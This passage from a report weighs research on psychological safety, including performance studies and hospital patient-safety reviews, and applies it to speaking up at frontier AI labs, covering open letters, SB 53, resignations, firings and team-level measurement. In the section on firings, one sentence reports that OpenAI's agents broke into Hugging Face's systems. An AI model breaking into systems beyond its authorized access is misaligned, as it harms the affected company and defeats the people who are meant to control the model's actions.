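The slope of this curve is *b* + 2*c* × safety. For an inverted U, the slope has to fall as safety rises, so *c* must be negative. Psych Safety found that *c* was positive for six of the paper's seven outcomes. A positive *c* bends the curve upward, so each extra unit of safety does more good (or less harm) than the one before. This is the opposite of what the paper's main claim predicts, though it doesn't rule out a small dip among the very safest employees.

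These are specific points about printed coefficients, and they matter more than the critic's motives. However, outsiders cannot settle them by rerunning the analysis. Psych Safety found no data files in the online project listed in the paper as the location of its data when it checked on November 15, 2026.

The researchers also assumed that the work was routine without measuring whether it was, which is questionable for employees of knowledge-based companies and biomedical start-ups. Nurses follow protocols, but they also have to notice when a protocol has gone wrong and say so, as with the drug errors that first interested Edmondson. None of the five studies measured distraction, the proposed cause of the decline.

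The retail study is harder to dismiss because its performance measures came from outside the stores. Where accountability was low, stores with more psychological safety had worse service and lower productivity. Even Psych Safety considers it the strongest of the five studies. But it covers only one chain, and performance under low accountability declined steadily rather than following an inverted U. Only one of the four outcomes used to test accountability showed the predicted slope at the usual level of statistical significance, so the accountability result is weak on its own, though it is in the same direction as the result from the New York schools.

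Managers heard a much bolder version. *Becker's Hospital Review*, summarizing a 2024 *Harvard Business Review* article about the research, reported that performance declined when safety went from average to high. If the critique is right about the slopes, performance was still improving over most of that range. Edmondson and Kerrissey (2025), also in *Harvard Business Review*, called the trade-off between psychological safety and performance a common misconception. Given the results from the stores and the schools, that also goes a little too far. The fairest reading is that high psychological safety may bring little or no benefit where nobody feels answerable for results, and that nobody has proven there is a general level above which it hurts performance.

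### Patient harm and the problem with counting reports

Performance ratings and test scores are indirect evidence for an organization whose main worry is serious harm. Hospitals should provide better evidence, because they keep records of infections, injuries and mistakes. Montgomery and colleagues searched eight databases for studies that compared psychological safety with objective patient-safety outcomes, excluding studies that measured patient safety only by asking staff for their opinion. Of the 89 papers they read in full, nine qualified.

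Eight of the nine studies came from the United States, and 88% of the participants were nurses. Five studies found a statistically significant relationship. The outcomes were too different to average, and Montgomery and colleagues called the evidence "equivocal".

Even five out of nine makes the evidence sound better than it is. By Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, a commentary on the review, five of the nine outcomes concern reporting, such as how many errors staff reported or whether they would report an imagined incident. Psychological safety is supposed to change reporting, so a count of reports can't also serve as an independent record of harm. The number of reports depends on two things:

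reports = errors × the share of errors that staff report

Suppose one ward makes 40 errors in a month and reports a quarter of them, while another makes 20 and reports half. Both file 10 reports, though the second ward makes half as many errors. If the first ward's staff then become willing to report three-quarters of their errors, its reports triple to 30 without any more errors. A manager who judged wards by the number of reports would think the first had become more dangerous, and might teach its staff to keep quiet again.

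The number of reported errors can also fall for good or bad reasons. In one of the nine studies, Brimhall and colleagues found fewer reported errors among hospital employees with higher psychological safety. Those teams may have learned from earlier mistakes and made fewer, or they may have sorted out small problems in conversation without filing a report. Ridley and colleagues suggested something like the second explanation for heart and chest surgery teams, whose errors tended to fall after teamwork training while reporting did not significantly rise. But the teams' overall psychological safety scores hardly changed, so the training results provide little evidence about the effect of psychological safety.

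The remaining significant results do not clearly show that patients came to less harm either. Anderson and colleagues found that psychiatric units with lower psychological safety used physical restraint more, while units with higher safety used seclusion more. Staff may see seclusion as gentler than restraint, but it is still a last resort. The review's table lists the outcome of the study by Halbesleben and colleagues as occupational injuries, meaning harm to staff, but its text describes the reporting of medical errors.

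The review has other inconsistencies. Its abstract gives ventilator-associated events as an example of a significant result, but the only study of them, by Arnetz and colleagues, found no significant relationship. Its results section describes a negative link between psychological safety and reported errors in a Belgian study by Leroy and colleagues, but Psych Safety points out that the study's own abstract links more psychological safety with more reporting. That result is worth checking against the original study.

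The Arnetz study matters most here because infection counts depend much less on whether a nurse admits a mistake. It found no significant link between a unit's psychological safety and bloodstream infections, urinary tract infections or ventilator-associated events. One study of this size could easily miss a modest effect, especially as infections also depend on staffing and how ill patients are. But hospitals still lack good direct evidence that psychological safety reduces harm to patients.

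The evidence is somewhat better on which problems people report. Jung and colleagues gave 78 radiation oncology staff five scenarios about a patient with a pacemaker, each closer to harming the patient than the last. Psychological safety predicted willingness to report, and did so more strongly the closer the near miss came to harm. It may therefore help least with early, ambiguous signs, which staff may not recognize as worth reporting.

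Willingness to speak up in a scenario is also different from filing a real report. In another radiation oncology study that Montgomery and colleagues describe, physicians reported the highest psychological safety of any profession, but staff in professions that reported less of it were more likely to use the incident reporting system. Physicians may have had other ways to get a problem fixed, or been less likely to see filing reports as their job.

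## What the evidence implies for frontier AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of the hospital and school studies. Most public information about speaking up inside them comes from open letters, policy papers, news reports and people who resigned or lost their jobs. These sources describe individual cases, sometimes in detail, but give little idea of how safe the rest of the staff feel.

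### From an open letter to a scorecard

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found serious worries about safety among workers at leading AI companies. Three months later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the signatories objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing concerns. They also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

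The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, create an anonymous way to raise concerns, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. Only the request about culture resembles psychological safety, since the others concern contracts, procedures and punishment.

In 2025 the idea appeared in proposals for how labs should manage risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recommends a speak-up culture as part of governance. It also recommends an audit function that can challenge decisions and is "isolated from peer pressure dynamics". This precaution is sensible because it doesn't depend on people being willing to contradict their boss in a meeting. *The California Report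 on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, lists whistleblower protections among the main ways to learn more than developers choose to publish.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, then turned the recommendations of Campos and colleagues into a scorecard of 65 criteria and used it to rate the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. The governance score included risk culture, of which speak-up culture was a part. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%.

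These scores rate companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not match practice. A company could earn points for a speak-up policy that its engineers distrust, or score zero even though its staff argue freely, because it has no written policy. The scorecard is useful for holding companies to their commitments, but it does not measure psychological safety.

### What California law protects

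OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California, where the frontier AI law SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a "catastrophic" danger or a violation of the law itself. Sayidali and colleagues describe the threshold for "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The statute covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may therefore not qualify. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who supervises them or has authority to investigate or fix the problem. The statute does not list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates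 to anyone who uses it.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. Employees who report such a violation probably have stronger legal protection than those who report a danger that no document mentions. But many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate", and it is hard to prove that a company violated such wording. Vague frameworks may therefore weaken the legal protection of staff as well as public accountability.

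California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger was not catastrophic. The bill was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

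Companies have also changed their own rules. The Information reports that OpenAI updated its whistleblower policy after Anthropic took similar steps, although both had lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

### Open dissent in late 2026

Some lab employees criticize their employers publicly. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, an Axios report of October 2, described elite researchers who did so online and sometimes changed company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Staff also said they had helped push OpenAI to work more closely with state lawmakers. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company ultimately based its positions on what it was seeing in its own technology.

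The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. This is good evidence that some Anthropic employees were willing to criticize the company under their own names.

When top researchers speak up, it is weaker evidence of psychological safety. According to Curi, the best researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them great leverage over their employers. They may speak up because they can easily find another job, while a junior tester who depends on her salary or visa stays quiet. They may also think the danger is serious enough to speak up despite the personal consequences.

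Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm*, published on November 24 and based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' strongest unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Employees told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and some felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. People who talk to reporters are not a random sample of staff, so the article can't show how common these views are.

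OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and cited delays in training a recent model so that the company could improve its security. Anthropic's leaders had also publicly acknowledged part of the problem. In September its alignment lead quoted an essay in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

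David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned from the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he said that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's main objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, is that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable.

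In these passages Robinson describes a company that finds problems by releasing products and then fixes them, rather than colleagues who are afraid to talk. Edmondson's theory favors that kind of learning. But Stelling and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could be irreversible, which leaves little chance to learn from mistakes. A lab could therefore have very open teams and still take risks it shouldn't.

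### Three reasons a warning fails

A warning can fail because the person who should give it fears colleagues' reactions, because they fear formal or financial retaliation, or because leaders hear it and go ahead anyway. Psychological safety relates to each of these causes differently.

Some employees stay silent because they fear how colleagues will react. For example, an evaluator who sees an odd test result the day before a launch might say nothing because it may be a bug in her own code and the whole team is waiting. This is the interpersonal risk that Edmondson defined, and psychological safety addresses it directly. Even here, labs should have modest expectations, because in the 2017 meta-analysis psychological safety accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how much people speak up.

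None of the well-known lab cases clearly involves someone who kept quiet in a meeting out of fear, but this doesn't show that such fear is rare. Public cases come almost entirely from people who did speak up, so they overrepresent retaliation and warnings that leaders ignored.

Fear of formal or financial retaliation can come from a contract, which kind and open-minded teammates cannot change. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and The Information says it has since removed the policy.

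Dismissals are harder to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that remaining staff will decide for themselves whether it was retaliation.

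On October 1, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three dispute this, and the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) gives their side. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Another, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations.

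Koch and his co-authors advocate for whistleblowers, and outsiders can't tell from the public record which account is right. A lab has real secrets to protect, and a breach of confidentiality can be a fair reason to fire someone. But staff who believe the researchers' account will probably be more careful about talking to evaluators, whether or not it is true.

Psychological safety can reduce informal retaliation, such as a manager giving a critic duller work or a worse review, but it cannot protect an employee's equity, job or legal position from the company itself.

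**Leaders may hear a warning and proceed anyway.** Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Since the leaders already knew his views, more psychological safety would not obviously have changed their priorities, though it might have helped if other executives agreed with him and were too cautious to say so.

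Leaders may have good reasons to go ahead despite a warning, but if they never explain those reasons, people may stop offering warnings. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan found that speaking up was more closely related to whether people thought they could have an impact than to how safe they felt. This suggests that if a lab ignores its staff, they could stop speaking up even when they aren't afraid.

### Are formal channels enough?

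If contracts, retaliation and stubborn leaders cause so many of the known failures, a lab might do better to focus on hotlines, legal protection and independent audits. The counterargument is that people who are afraid won't use them. Filing a formal complaint is a bigger step than asking a question in a meeting, and an employee who expects colleagues to work out who filed the complaint may neither file one nor ask the question.

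The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, found that in most of the AI and technology cases it examined, people went outside the company after raising their concerns internally had failed. It also found that over the past year, far more insiders had raised concerns anonymously through journalists than in public. Both findings suggest that how a company responds when someone first raises a concern matters a great deal. They do not show that fear keeps people from using internal channels, because AIWI's cases leave out anyone who stayed silent or whose concern the company resolved.

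The hospital evidence complicates the counterargument. In one of the radiation oncology studies that Montgomery and colleagues reviewed, the professions with less psychological safety used the incident reporting system more. Some people may file a report to avoid a conversation. A lab therefore can't assume that staff feel safe because they often use its reporting channel, or that a frightened team will never use it.

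Whistleblower law and psychological safety are both weak at bringing out early, ambiguous warning signs. A strange test result falls far short of SB 53's catastrophic threshold, and few people would file a complaint about it. If the near-miss study by Jung and colleagues applies here, psychological safety may not help much either. This suggests that labs should not rely on individual courage to get such signs reported. Before a launch, they could ask every evaluator to name the result that worries them most, so that raising doubts becomes part of the job.

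Better data may be coming. AIWI has worked with Coventry University on an anonymous survey of employees at six frontier developers about what stops them from speaking up. Participation is voluntary, and AIWI says it will not compare companies.

### What a company average can hide

An invented example shows why a lab should not rely on one company-wide score. Suppose a lab has 20 teams of equal size and measures psychological safety on a scale from 1 to 5. Nineteen teams score 4.3, and the team that tests new models for dangerous abilities scores 2.5. The company average is:

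(19 × 4.3 + 2.5) ÷ 20 = 4.21

An executive who sees only the company average of 4.21 will conclude that staff feel safe, but the evaluation team, the people most likely to discover a serious danger, do not. Even if that team gave the lowest possible score of 1, the average would fall only to about 4.14. If the other 19 teams each gained 0.1, the average would rise to about 4.3 even though nothing had improved for the evaluation team.

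The differences between teams in Edmondson's 1999 study and the hospital-unit results of Domingo and colleagues suggest that labs should measure psychological safety by team and look first at the teams closest to the risk. Neither study included AI developers.

Scores for small teams can be misleading. In a team of eight whose members' answers typically differ from the team average by about one point, the standard error of that average is about 0.35 (1 ÷ √8). The evaluation team's gap of 1.8 is far too large to be due to chance, but a gap of 0.3 could easily be. People in a small team may also answer too favorably because they fear their manager will recognize their answers, which would make the least safe teams look safer than they are. An outside body could collect the answers and withhold individual responses from the company.

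Newcomers can also raise a lab's average score for psychological safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Robinson, after three and a half years at OpenAI, wrote that he was "among the longest-tenured employees" there. If AI researchers lose their early sense of safety, as the healthcare workers studied by Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson did, a fast-growing lab's average will overstate how safe its longer-serving staff feel. That study is a reason to report results by length of service as well as by team.

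### Accountability, and a record of each concern

A lab that raises psychological safety should also decide what people are accountable for. The New York schools study by Higgins and colleagues suggests that safety without felt accountability may bring little benefit, though school test results are very different from model evaluations. In a lab, the kind of accountability matters at least as much as the amount. If a team is accountable only for its launch date, more accountability could make people less willing to report a problem that would delay the launch. This suggests that labs should hold named leaders accountable for how they handle safety concerns, and evaluators accountable for reporting what they find.

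Pearsall and Ellis's study of cheating among students gives another reason to do this. By inference, members of an open team under deadline pressure might find it easier to propose skipping a test. A rule requiring written approval from someone outside the team before anyone drops a required test would prevent the team from acting on such a proposal alone.

Labs should also track what happens to each concern instead of judging themselves by how many they receive. This inference rests on the hospital studies reviewed by Montgomery and colleagues, where a rise in reports could mean more errors or more honesty about them. A useful record would include the date, the concern, the person responsible for answering it, the decision and the reasons. Someone who reports to the board rather than the head of the product should be able to read it.

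Such a record would help separate the three failures. If evaluators later tell an outside interviewer about worries that never entered the record, fear of colleagues or of retaliation is a likely cause. If the worries were recorded but nobody answered them, the people who should have replied are at fault. If leaders answered and went ahead, the board can at least judge their reasons. SB 53 already requires part of this through monthly updates on anonymous reports about catastrophic risks. Extending that requirement to smaller concerns should encourage more people to speak up, though this is an inference from Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan's result about impact.
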